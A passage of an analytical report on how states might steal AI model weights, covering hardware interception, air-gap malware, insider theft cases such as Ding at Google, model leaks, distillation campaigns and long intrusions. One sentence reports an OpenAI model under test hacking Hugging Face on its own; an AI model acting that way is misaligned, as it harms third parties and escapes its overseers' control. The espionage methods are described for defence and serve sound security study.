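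The inquiry concluded that the Swiss government should not buy encryption from foreign suppliers, because it can check or influence a design only if the maker develops and builds the device in Switzerland. Few AI developers could follow such a rule. They do have one advantage over Crypto's customers, because the standard encryption methods are now public and researchers everywhere look for weaknesses in them. But customers can still inspect little of the chips that carry out the encryption and store the keys.

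### Equipment that the NSA intercepted in transit

Even if a supplier is honest, spies can tamper with its equipment after it leaves the factory. *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010), a leaked internal newsletter article by the head of an NSA unit, describes how the agency intercepted shipments of servers, routers and other network equipment. Staff took the shipments to a secret location, installed implants that would later contact the NSA, repacked the equipment and sent it on.

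The article's example is equipment for Syria's state telecommunications company. One implant made contact after several months, and the NSA unexpectedly discovered that the country's mobile phone network ran over the same equipment. The agency began collecting records of who called whom and where they were, and the access also led it to other networks in the region.

Customers had some warning that deliveries were being intercepted. WILL's *Report Details NSA’s Alleged High-Tech Tricks For Snaring Data* describes an article on the interceptions in the German magazine Der Spiegel, in which technology companies denied helping to modify their products. A photograph from the leaked files later showed people opening a box with Cisco's logo on it. Cisco's general counsel objected publicly, according to Techdirt's *Cisco Goes Straight To The President To Complain About The NSA*.

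The newsletter is strong evidence that the practice existed. Its author was writing for colleagues and had a reason to boast about results, but little reason to invent the method. The author described such operations as "some of the most productive" that the NSA's hacking unit carried out, which suggests they were fairly routine in 2010.

To detect the tampering, the Syrians would have had to inspect the equipment on arrival and compare its built-in software with a copy obtained separately. Checking the supplier would not have helped. Blocking internet connections would have defeated the SolarWinds back door, but it would have been harder here because the equipment was part of the network that carried Syria's internet traffic.

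### The disputed Supermicro chips

In October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese agents had planted tiny chips on server boards made by Supermicro, an American hardware company. The reported targets were more than 30 organisations, including Apple and Amazon, according to SecurityWeek's *UK, US Security Agencies Deny Investigating Chinese Spy Chips*. If true, this would be the most relevant case for AI developers, because Supermicro now sells many of the servers that run AI models.

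Bloomberg had 17 anonymous sources. A passage reprinted by DataCentreNews UK lists six current and former national security officials, two people inside Amazon's cloud business and three inside Apple. The number of sources makes it less likely that the story was invented, but the passage doesn't make clear how many of them had seen a chip themselves.

The companies denied the story in unusually blunt terms. Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, called it "100 percent a lie", and within three weeks Apple, Amazon and Supermicro had all asked Bloomberg to retract it. The first government statements were more cautious. ITPro's *US DHS and UK's NCSC defend Apple and Amazon's denial* quotes the Department of Homeland Security as having no reason to doubt the companies, which could mean only that it had not investigated. Later the secretary of homeland security and the director of national intelligence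 went further, saying they had no evidence for the story.

*Bloomberg story to fuel suspicion of China's hardware* (2018) noted that nobody had corroborated the claim three weeks after Bloomberg published it. Bloomberg made further allegations in 2021, but nobody has publicly produced an altered board. Supermicro replied to the 2021 allegations that it had never found a malicious chip, even after hiring an outside firm to look, and that no customer or government agency had ever told it of one.

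The companies had a commercial interest in denying the story, and officials may have had secrets to protect. But planted chips are physical objects, and more than 30 organisations supposedly had them. If each had even a 10% chance of letting a board reach the public, independently of the others, the chance of none appearing would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. The calculation means much less if the government collected and classified all the boards, because all 30 outcomes would then depend on one decision.

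The story therefore deserves very little weight as a past case and should not count toward estimates of how often states tamper with hardware. AI developers still have reason to take precautions, because the NSA's own newsletter shows that a state can tamper with servers before they reach the customer.

### What 17 families of malware show about isolation

The security company ESET (2021) compared all 17 publicly known sets of malicious programs built to spy on air-gapped networks. Although some were 15 years apart, all used USB drives to carry data across the gap and attacked computers running Windows.

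Most of these attacks worked in two stages. The attackers first infected an ordinary online computer, usually by email or a malicious link. When someone plugged a USB drive into that computer, the attackers' program hid a copy of itself on the drive, which the person then carried to an isolated computer. Stolen files came back the same way. In a few cases no online computer was involved, which suggests that the attackers had somebody on site.

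About half could only send data out, so the attackers had to decide in advance what to steal and could not change the selection later. Academic researchers have shown more exotic ways to get data out of an isolated computer without a removable drive, but ESET found no confirmed case of their use in a real attack. A defender should therefore control removable drives strictly before addressing these other methods.

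Seventeen is small compared with the more than 100 serious operations a year that RAND attributes to each top cyber power. The true figure is certainly higher than 17, because security companies find new malware through reports from their products, which isolated computers don't send. According to SecurityWeek, one of the 17 dated from 2005 and became public only in 2014.

The attacks have continued. ESET later described a group called GoldenJackal, whose tools stole data from isolated government systems in Europe. According to TechRadar's *European government systems hit by air-gap malware attack*, there were at least three such thefts, and nobody knows who the group works for.

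Air gaps make theft harder. The attackers needed special tools, had little control once inside, and depended on someone else's habits with USB drives. These limits matter even more when the target is model weights. A spy can learn a lot from a few documents, which fit easily on a drive that an employee carries for other reasons. An incomplete set of weights is worth far less than the full set, which would take up most or all of a large drive.

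All 17 attacked Windows, while AI developers mostly run their models on Linux. This difference is less reassuring because attackers write malware for the computers their targets use, and the known targets used Windows.

### How exposed AI data centres are

An AI data centre contains hardware from many countries. American companies design most of the leading AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and their memory comes largely from South Korea. Other companies assemble the servers, often in Taiwan or Mexico. The network equipment, power supplies, cooling pumps, door locks and cameras all have different makers and parts suppliers. No developer can watch all of these factories and shipments.

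RAND's expert scores are the most useful published assessment of how feasible such attacks are. The high scores for compromised services and equipment cover software as well as hardware, so they probably overstate how easy it is to tamper with a server. Digital access to air-gapped networks scored only 2 at OC4 but 4 at OC5. Stuxnet is consistent with the OC5 score, but the OC4 score may be slightly low, given how many different groups wrote the malware in ESET's survey.

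What an attacker gains depends on which part they tamper with:

| Equipment | What tampering could give an attacker | What would limit the damage |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips and servers | A position close to the decrypted weights | Limits on what can leave the network |
| Network equipment | Control over the traffic, possibly including those same limits | A second device from a different maker that enforces the limits separately |
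| Power, cooling and building controls | A foothold on site, or the means to shut the data centre down | A separate network with no route to the weights |

Network equipment probably deserves the most attention, because a tampered router may be the same device that is supposed to block suspicious outgoing traffic. An attacker who has tampered only with a server still has to send terabytes of data past those controls.

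Building controls are the closest match to Stuxnet. The firms that install and maintain cooling and power systems need access to the site, connect their own laptops, and often keep plans of their clients' buildings. They are also likely to have weaker security than the AI developer, just as the Iranian automation companies presumably had weaker security than the enrichment plant.

Inspecting a sample of servers can reveal tampering that affects all of them, but will rarely catch tampering that affects only a few. Suppose a developer takes apart 100 of its 10,000 servers. If someone altered every server at the factory, the inspectors have 100 chances to notice. If someone altered only ten in transit, there is about a 10% chance that the sample includes any of them. The NSA used the second method, altering selected equipment in transit. Automatically checking the built-in software on every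 machine is therefore more useful than taking a few apart, though it may miss an added chip.

A large buyer is also easy to identify. AI developers and their cloud providers announce where they are building, so a spy agency could easily guess what a shipment of thousands of AI chips to one of those sites is for. Developers and cloud providers could make interception harder by using trusted carriers and not telling suppliers which machines will hold the weights.

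### Why such operations are rare

These operations take time and specialist skills. Symantec guessed that Stuxnet needed five to ten core developers for about six months, not counting testers and managers. De Volkskrant reported a far higher figure of $1 billion to $2 billion, which one of its sources attributed to Michael Hayden, the head of the CIA at the time. Specialists including Costin Raiu, a former head of research at Kaspersky, doubted that figure. Schneier (2013), in *More on Stuxnet*, quotes Langner's estimate that well over half of the development cost went into hiding the attack. The attackers had to build a working copy of the centrifuges to disguise the damage as ordinary breakdowns. Someone stealing weights would have no such expense, so Stuxnet's cost is a poor guide to what that theft would cost.

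The Crypto AG operation was cheap and even made money, but it depended on a relationship with the founder that began nearly two decades before the purchase. A state that wanted today's frontier model could not wait that long. Intercepting a delivery takes much less preparation, although the Syrian equipment still took months to make contact.

ESET's *GoldenJackal APT group with air gap capable tools targets systems in Europe* (2024) notes that breaching an isolated network takes far more resources than breaching one connected to the internet, and that only advanced groups of the kind states run have built tools for it. Attackers can lose that investment if their tools are discovered. Stuxnet had spread far beyond its target, to about 100,000 computers, by September 2010, and security companies then published analyses of how it worked. According to SecurityWeek, most of the tools in ESET's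 survey fell out of use soon after they were exposed.

States also have easier options. Russian intelligence got into the email of Microsoft's senior staff by guessing a password, and a state will usually try a method like this before it tampers with hardware. Hardware tampering and attacks on isolated networks may therefore become more common as AI developers close the easier routes. If a developer isolates its weights well, the remaining attackers will probably be those who can intercept a shipment or infect a contractor's laptop.

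## Recruited and planted employees: from General Electric to Google

An attacker who can't get into a well-defended network from outside can look for an insider, as the makers of Stuxnet reportedly did. An intelligence service may recruit an employee with money or flattery, coerce one with threats, or get its own person hired. Other insiders act alone and look for a buyer or patron, so a state may get involved late or not at all.

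These differences affect which defences work. A background check may expose an applicant using a false name, but it can't detect a motive that an honest applicant develops three years later.

### What Linwei Ding took from Google

Ding joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019 and worked on the software that runs its AI data centres. His job allowed him to read confidential files but not to take them. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he copied some of these files to a personal cloud account between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023.

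In June 2022 the head of Rongshu, a young technology company in Beijing, offered him the post of chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, in Shanghai. That November he circulated among his colleagues a company document saying that they just needed to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform.

The files described Google's own AI chips, the machines it builds around them, the software that makes thousands of chips work together, and a custom network card. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* reports that prosecutors counted 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages in all. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* gives a figure of more than 2,000 pages, which probably covers only the trade secrets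 in the charges.

None of those secrets were model weights. The files could have helped someone build a supercomputer for training models, but not run any of Google's models. The case is also weak evidence of how easily an employee could copy weights, because Ding took fewer than four documents a day on average. Even at a megabyte per page, everything he took would come to 14 gigabytes.

### How Google found out

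Google logged its employees' file transfers and used software and analysts to look for suspicious activity, but Ding disguised his copying well enough to avoid immediate detection. Google first noticed a later upload, which he made on 2 December 2023 while in China. He told an investigator that he had wanted evidence of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He did not mention the earlier files, and later that month he downloaded them to his own computer.

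Around 29 December, three days after Ding resigned, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. It then searched his past network activity and found the uploads. Camera footage showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office on three days when Ding was in China. The colleague told Google that Ding had asked for this.

By then about 19 months had passed since the first upload. Google had the records it needed to find the theft, but apparently did not review them after the first warning. An AI developer that catches an employee moving one confidential file should check what else that person has copied, regardless of what the employee signs.

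### What the court record shows about China's role

In January 2026 a jury found Ding guilty of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Theft of trade secrets requires no link to a state, but for economic espionage prosecutors must prove that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Judge Vince Chhabria had ruled earlier in the case that the foreign government need not have sponsored or coordinated the theft, according to Courthouse News.

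Prosecutors had some evidence of such an intention. In late 2023 Ding applied to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, promising to help China match international computing power. A Zhisuan memo from that December described plans to sell services to state-controlled organisations. But the copying had ended in the spring, and Chhabria doubted that plans from the autumn could prove what Ding had intended months earlier.

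On 20 August 2026, Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. His ruling, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), found no indication that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government or that Ding meant to give it the secrets. At most, it found, Ding had come to want to "make money off the Chinese government". In June, Chhabria had found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026).

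The theft convictions stand, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. He also imposed a fine, reported as $2,500 in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) and as $25,000 by Business Today (2026). Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). The sanctions show how the American government views the case, but they are not evidence that China directed the theft.

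On the public record, Ding acted alone. His case is good evidence that one employee can take a great deal from a company with excellent security, but very weak evidence of how hard China tries to steal from such companies.

Peter Williams, a manager at the American defence contractor L3Harris, is a clearer example of an insider who found a buyer. In October 2025 he pleaded guilty to stealing hacking tools and selling them to a Russian broker that advertised the Russian government as a customer. The United States sanctioned the broker, Operation Zero, and its owner in February 2026 (King & Spalding, *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets*, 2026). Brokers like this let an insider sell to a state without meeting a spy, and someone who had copied model weights might look for one.

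### Employees whom states recruited

The state's role is not in doubt in the case of Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security. From at least 2013, he used false names to approach experts at aviation companies. In March 2017 an associate invited an engineer at General Electric's aviation business to give a talk at a university in Nanjing. Xu met the engineer there, posing as a member of a science association, and paid him for the visit. In early 2018 Xu began to ask him for technical details, and then for a list of the files on his work computer.

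By then the FBI and General Electric had learned of the trip, and the engineer was cooperating with them, with the company deciding what he sent. Xu travelled to Belgium in April 2018 to meet the engineer. Belgium arrested Xu and later extradited him to the United States, where a Cincinnati jury convicted him in 2021 of attempting and conspiring to steal trade secrets and commit economic espionage. He received a 20-year sentence but returned to China in a prisoner exchange in 2024.

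No public evidence suggests that Xu got any real secrets from this engineer. But Xu was patient, and about ten months passed between the invitation and the first serious request. AI researchers also get many paid invitations to speak abroad. Nearly all are harmless, but the first request from Xu's associate was harmless too.

Saudi Arabia had more success at Twitter. American prosecutors accused two employees, Ahmad Abouammo and Ali Alzabarah, of giving Saudi officials information about critics of the government. Abouammo, who managed media relations in the Middle East, received a luxury watch and at least $300,000. Alzabarah, an engineer, looked up data on more than 6,000 accounts in 2015. Twitter confronted him that December, and he left for Saudi Arabia the next day. A jury convicted Abouammo in 2022 of acting as an unregistered Saudi agent, among other crimes. Alzabarah did not need users'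 private data for his job, but Twitter's systems let him see it.

In October 2026, US prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had joined OpenAI in July 2025, with planting a hidden audio recorder at the company (US Department of Justice, *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI's staff found the recorder on 30 September in a conference room that executives used, and estimated that it had been there for about two days. According to Kanchwala's *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (2026), the complaint states that Alfozan had no authority to enter the room.

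*OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (Moon, 2026) reports that prosecutors added in November that Alfozan had uploaded files to a personal storage service and photographed confidential ones. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* adds that he was allegedly in contact with the Saudi royal family, and that a Saudi military official bought the plane tickets his family used to leave the country. No court has tested any of this. *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (Combs, 2026) reports that Alfozan is free on bond and that his lawyer looks forward to defending the case. If the allegations are true, this would be much closer to state espionage against an AI developer than Ding's case, though nothing public suggests that it involved weights.

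### Coercion and false identities

Coercion is harder to document, because a victim who gives in has good reason to keep quiet. In the 1950s, for example, Soviet intelligence photographed John Vassall, a clerk at the British embassy in Moscow, having sex with men, which was then a crime in Britain. It used the pictures to blackmail him into handing over naval secrets, which he did for about seven years until his arrest in 1962. Today a state might instead threaten relatives who live within its reach.

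North Korea has placed people in companies on a much larger scale. Its workers apply for remote IT jobs under stolen or invented identities, and accomplices in the United States keep the company laptops in their homes so the workers appear to be in the country. In 2022 the State Department, the Treasury and the FBI warned that North Korea had sent out thousands of skilled IT workers, some of whom earned more than $300,000 a year. United Nations investigators later estimated that the workers together brought in $250 million to $600 million a year. An Arizona woman who went to prison in 2025 had helped them get jobs at 309 American businesses, using the identities of 68 Americans.

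Most of these workers seem to want wages, which help pay for North Korea's weapons programmes. But the FBI warned in January 2025 that some had stolen their employers' code and demanded money for it. In another case, prosecutors said a worker abroad accessed export-controlled files at a Californian defence company that develops AI-powered equipment. So the number of infiltrated companies is a good measure of how often ordinary hiring checks fail, but not of how many spies there are.

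Anthropic disclosed in its share prospectus that people "seeking employment under false identities" have also targeted it, and that it expects more of this. It did not say who they were or whether it had hired any. Employers would stop most of the North Korean schemes by meeting each new employee in person to check their identity and hand over the laptop, because the schemes depend on employers not doing this. These checks would not catch a trained spy who applies under their own name with real qualifications.

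| How the insider comes to help | Documented case | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Acts alone and seeks a buyer or patron | Ding at Google, Williams at L3Harris | Unusual copying, an undeclared second job |
| A state recruits them | Abouammo at Twitter, Xu's attempt at General Electric | Undeclared payments or contacts |
| A state coerces them | Vassall at the British embassy | The employee's own report, if they feel safe making one |
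| A state places them through hiring | North Korean remote workers | Identity checks in person |

### AI companies hire from intelligence agencies

In November 2026 the Financial Times reported that leading AI companies were hiring from American intelligence agencies to protect themselves from foreign spies. The article, summarised in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), relied on a person familiar with each company's plans.

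OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and uses turnstiles and tented areas to close off parts of its offices. A former FBI official has run its corporate security since August 2025, and a former head of the National Security Agency sits on its board. Anthropic has recruited intelligence veterans to watch its own staff in "internal risk" roles, and its national security advisory council includes a former deputy director of the CIA. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building closed to its other employees, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

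People who have recruited spies should be good at recognising attempts to recruit one. But these reports cover hiring and office design, not how many employees can read the weights or whether the new staff have caught anyone. Walls and turnstiles would also have done little to stop Ding, who was allowed in the building.

### Limiting what any employee can copy

A developer can't reliably tell which employee will turn, so it makes sense to limit what any one of them can do. The simplest way is to give fewer people access. Suppose, for illustration, that each person with access has a one in 1,000 chance per year of trying to steal the weights. The chance of at least one attempt in a year is then about 63% if 1,000 people have access and about 5% if 50 do.

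A developer can also require two people to approve any action that would expose or move the full weights. A thief then needs an accomplice or a careless colleague. The careless colleague is more likely, because people approve requests from colleagues they trust, much as someone scanned Ding's badge for him. The approval rule works better if the person asking can't choose who approves. The rule also has to cover the administrators of the approval system, who could otherwise switch it off.

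The most useful measure is probably to have staff test and train models through a narrow interface too, so that they never handle the weight file. This protects against all the insiders in the table and against an intruder who has taken over an honest employee's account.

These controls slow down research. Some researchers study the numbers inside a model as it runs, so the interface has to let some of that data out, and engineers may have to extend the interface for each new kind of experiment. An urgent repair at night may have to wait because few people can approve it. A developer under pressure from competitors will be tempted to grant exceptions, and each exception is a way around the controls. The controls also do little to protect training methods and plans, which employees carry in their heads and discuss in meetings.

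### Suspicion by nationality

Many people object that efforts to catch foreign spies end up treating employees as suspects because of where they or their parents were born. Chhabria raised a similar worry about Ding's prosecution in April 2025, when he said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. He still let the case go ahead, and in June 2026 he rejected Ding's claim that prosecutors had improperly kept people of Chinese descent off the jury.

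Other defendants had done nothing criminal. Times Higher Education's *China spying case ends as US judge acquits Anming Hu* reports that a judge cleared Hu, a scientist, of defrauding NASA, finding no evidence that he had meant to deceive the agency. Hu's lawyer believed that pressure to find Chinese espionage had led the FBI to invent a crime. In 2022, the Justice Department ended the programme behind such cases and conceded that the China Initiative, as it was called, had created a harmful perception of bias.

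AI developers would also lose staff they can't easily replace. The think tank MacroPolo found that in 2022 about 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions had earned their undergraduate degrees in China, slightly more than in the United States. If those researchers leave or never come, foreign competitors may gain more than they would from an occasional theft.

Defenders of closer vetting reply that states choose targets by origin. One of Xu's agents, Ji Chaoqun, gathered background information on eight possible recruits in the United States, all born in China or Taiwan. The pattern is real, and a company that ignored it would leave some of its staff exposed to pressure. But it is a better reason to help those employees than to distrust them. The General Electric engineer had not told his employer about his trip to Nanjing, and someone who expects to be treated as a suspect has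 even more reason to hide an approach from a foreign agent.

Nationality is also a poor filter. Abouammo was an American citizen, Williams is Australian, and the North Korean workers adopt false identities to suit the employer. Limits on copying apply to everyone and require no judgement about anyone's loyalty. *AI Security Priorities* seems to favour such limits over vetting. It recommends both personnel vetting and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights, but only the module is among its ten most important priorities.

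Some vetting is still reasonable for the few people who could get around the technical limits. It can cover foreign ties alongside debts, undeclared jobs and past conduct, and give the employee a chance to respond. For everyone else, a confidential place to report an odd invitation or a threat to a relative would add little burden, provided that employees who use it get help and keep their jobs.

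## What has been taken from AI developers so far

Ding left Google with thousands of pages about its computing systems but no model weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of anyone stealing weights as of December 2025, and no later case seems to have come to light by early December 2026. But weights have leaked at least twice, and outsiders have obtained other things that AI developers meant to keep private.

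### The incidents that come closest

| Incident | What outsiders got | Did weights leave? | Known state role |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff forum, 2023 | Employees' discussions of new technology | No | None |
| Meta's LLaMA, 2023 | The full model | Yes | None |
| Mistral model, 2024 | A compressed copy of an old model | Yes | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Use of a restricted model | None reported | None |

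In early 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's employees discussed the company's latest technologies. Fox Business' *Hacker accessed OpenAI's internal AI details in 2023 breach* (2024) summarises a New York Times account that relies on two people familiar with the incident. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. OpenAI told its staff and board that April, but not the public, because the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners. The public learned of the intrusion from the press more than a year later. OpenAI also didn't tell the police or the FBI, because its executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. They may well have been right, but they reached this view without consulting the agencies best placed to check it.

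Meta lost control of weights that it had shared with researchers. In February 2023 it let approved researchers download LLaMA, a language model whose largest version had 65 billion weights. Within days someone put the full model on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, where anyone could copy it. In a letter to Meta that June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley (2023) called this predictable and asked how many researchers Meta had approved and how it had vetted them.

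Something similar happened to the French company Mistral in January 2024, when an anonymous user posted a model on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. VentureBeat reports that Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access. The copy was quantised, meaning that it stored the weights as less precise numbers so that the model could run on smaller computers. It also carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a developer trace the source of a leaked copy. Mensch didn't demand that the copy be removed and only suggested that the poster credit Mistral. He would presumably have responded more strongly if the leaked model had been the company's best.

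In both leaks, the developer had already given the weights to people outside the company, so nobody had to break into its network. The leaks are therefore poor evidence of how easily a spy could break in. They do show that a developer depends on the security and honesty of everyone who receives a copy. Once either model was online, state attackers could download it and had no need to steal it.

The 2026 incident involved access to a model, not a copy of it. In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too good at hacking for general release, to about 40 companies. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private online chat began using the model on the day Anthropic announced it. One of them was an Anthropic contractor or worked for one, and leaked information about Anthropic's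 past practices helped the group guess where the model was. The group reportedly did not use it for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems.

David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random chat group had got in, China already had too. This was a guess that nothing in the report directly supports. Lindner made a better general point that thousands of people at those 40 companies probably had access, so somebody was likely to share it. Still, Anthropic could shut out an unauthorised user, but it could not stop someone who had a copy of the weights from using them.

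Attackers who compromised software packages at OpenAI in 2026 took some credentials, but there is no sign that they reached model weights. In July 2026, an OpenAI model under test hacked Hugging Face on its own, according to CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026).

### State intrusions at technology companies

Few of the publicly known cases at AI developers have a suspected link to a state. Figures for the wider technology industry better indicate which states are active, though they are much less specific to AI developers. CrowdStrike (2026) attributed more than 58% of state-sponsored targeted intrusions at technology companies between 1 April 2025 and 31 March 2026 to groups linked to China. These include companies in computer hardware, semiconductors, software, and IT services and consulting. TechInformed reports the full breakdown as 58.5% for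 China, 22% for North Korea, 14.6% for Iran and 4.9% for Russia.

These percentages leave out a North Korean group that gets its people hired as remote IT workers, because CrowdStrike thought the group's many operations would skew the data. The group accounted for 47% of state-sponsored interactive intrusions, in which a person works inside the victim's systems by hand. It isn't clear whether the 47% figure and the percentages above cover the same set of intrusions. If they do, including the group would cut China's share to about 31% and raise North Korea's to about 59%.

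The percentages may also be based on few intrusions. Neither CrowdStrike's summary nor its press release gives a total. The four shares match 24, 9, 6 and 2 intrusions out of 41, though larger totals would also fit. If there were only 41 intrusions, a few more or fewer discoveries would change the shares noticeably.

CrowdStrike (2026), which sells security services, said in a press release that China-linked groups were stepping up espionage "to steal the AI capabilities" they could not build fast enough. Its summary is more cautious, calling AI capabilities only "likely a high-value target". The examples in the summary also point to other aims, such as reaching government messages through email systems or gaining access to technology companies' customers.

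CrowdStrike did not name the targeted companies, according to Claims Journal's *Chinese Hackers Pose Biggest Espionage Threat to Tech Firms, CrowdStrike Says* (2026). The Chinese embassy in Washington replied that China opposes hacking, and it rejected "vilification and smears under the pretext of cybersecurity". The 58% figure is reasonable evidence that China-linked groups are very active against technology companies, but it does not measure how often they attack AI developers or try to steal model weights.

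### Copying a model through its answers

The largest known campaigns to copy American models used distillation, which does not require access to the models' weights. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the "student", on the answers of another, the "teacher". The developer sends the teacher many questions and tasks, collects the answers, and adjusts the student's weights until it gives similar ones. AI companies often do this with their own models to make smaller versions that cost less to run. The dispute is about companies that distill a competitor's model against the competitor's terms of use, often through false accounts.

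In February 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclosed distillation campaigns. According to Anthropic's figures, cited in Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of them. When Anthropic banned accounts, new ones replaced them within hours.

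In June, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba of an even larger campaign of 28.8 million exchanges with Claude, held through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June (Uren, 2026, *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*). Each account averaged about 26 exchanges a day. Many genuine customers use Claude that much, which helps explain why developers find these campaigns hard to stop.

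### The September 2026 advisory and China's reply

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. It alleges that since at least late 2024, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens from American models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The agencies consider distillation the core of the six companies' AI development and believe it saves them a lot of time and money.

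The agencies wrote that this happened "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a much weaker claim than saying the government ordered it or took part.

Some details also look unreliable. The agencies say DeepSeek's distillation for its R1 and V3 models took place between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of the models it used includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, objects that the agencies provided no evidence.

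Beijing rejected the accusations the next day. *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026) reports that foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning urged the United States to avoid "unfounded accusations or smears" and credited China's progress to its own technological strength. Four of the six companies (DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.AI) had no immediate comment. According to Chen and Li, the commerce ministry called the allegations groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. The ministry had also claimed in July that many American companies distil Chinese models.

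The ministry mostly disputes that distillation is wrong, and says much less about whether these companies did it. Whether it is wrong is open to argument, since American developers trained their own models on data scraped from the internet. Large-scale distillation very probably took place, because three competing American companies have reported similar campaigns. The exact numbers and the list of culprits are less certain, because the companies have a commercial interest in the complaint and the agencies may have relied on much of the same information.

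### What stolen weights would add

| | Distillation | Stolen weights |
|---|---|---|
| What the copier gets | A different model that imitates some of the original's abilities | The original model |
| What the copier still needs | A capable model to train, and the computers and engineers to train it | Computers to run the model, and its architecture |
| Which models are exposed | Those whose answers the copier can obtain | Any model the thief can reach, including unreleased ones |
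| What the developer can still do | Block accounts or change the answers | Nothing to the copy itself |

A student model learns only from the answers it sees, so it learns little from the teacher about subjects nobody asked the teacher about, and a refusal contains none of the information withheld. Someone with the weights has everything the model learned, including what it normally refuses to reveal. Just Security notes that the benefit of a distillation campaign is hard to measure from outside and probably depends on the ability in question and on how well the copier can use the data.

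Like a stolen model, a distilled model can have strong abilities and weaker restrictions, because the original developer's safeguards do not necessarily carry over to it. The main advantage of stealing the weights is that the thief gets the whole model at once, whereas a company that distils a model still has to do much of the work itself.

The developer also has more chances to interfere with distillation than with the use of stolen weights. The three agencies advise American companies to look for unusual patterns of use, share what they find, and subtly alter the answers their models give to suspected distillers. None of these measures works against a thief who runs the weights on their own computers.

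### Whether distillation makes theft more or less likely

The distillation campaigns, in which companies used tens of thousands of false accounts, show strong demand for what American models can do. It seems reasonable to expect some of the same demand for stolen weights.

But distillation takes less commitment than the number of accounts suggests. Uren describes a grey market that sells people in China access to Claude at 70% to 90% below the official price. Its customers include students, professors and programmers as well as AI companies, and some sellers pass records of their customers' exchanges to Chinese model makers. Some of the training data is therefore a by-product of ordinary use. Buying such records is weak evidence that a company would take part in a break-in, and even weaker evidence of what its government would do.

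Distillation may also reduce the need to steal weights. A company that can cheaply obtain much of a model's ability by training on its answers has less to gain from the weights, and stealing them would carry far greater legal and diplomatic risks than distillation. Just Security estimates that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023. If distillation helps keep that gap small, it also makes a stolen copy of a released model less valuable.

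Distillation works only as long as the copier can get useful answers from the model. If American companies succeed in blocking it, stolen weights will become more attractive. Distillation also can't replace theft when a developer keeps a model for its own use, or gives it only to a few customers whose access outsiders can't share. It probably weakens the incentive to steal models that anyone can pay to use, but has little effect on the incentive to steal models that developers hold back, which may be more capable.

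## How long intruders stayed, and how long copying a model would take

To steal a model, a state has to copy its weights. Whether it has time depends on how long its intruders can go unnoticed and how fast they can move data out of the developer's network.

### Long intrusions disclosed since 2023

Some of the longest known intrusions became public only in the past few years. Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group, broke into American utilities and other essential services. In February 2024, American agencies said they had seen signs that it had kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years. They believed the group was preparing to disrupt those services in a crisis, so it had little reason to move much data.

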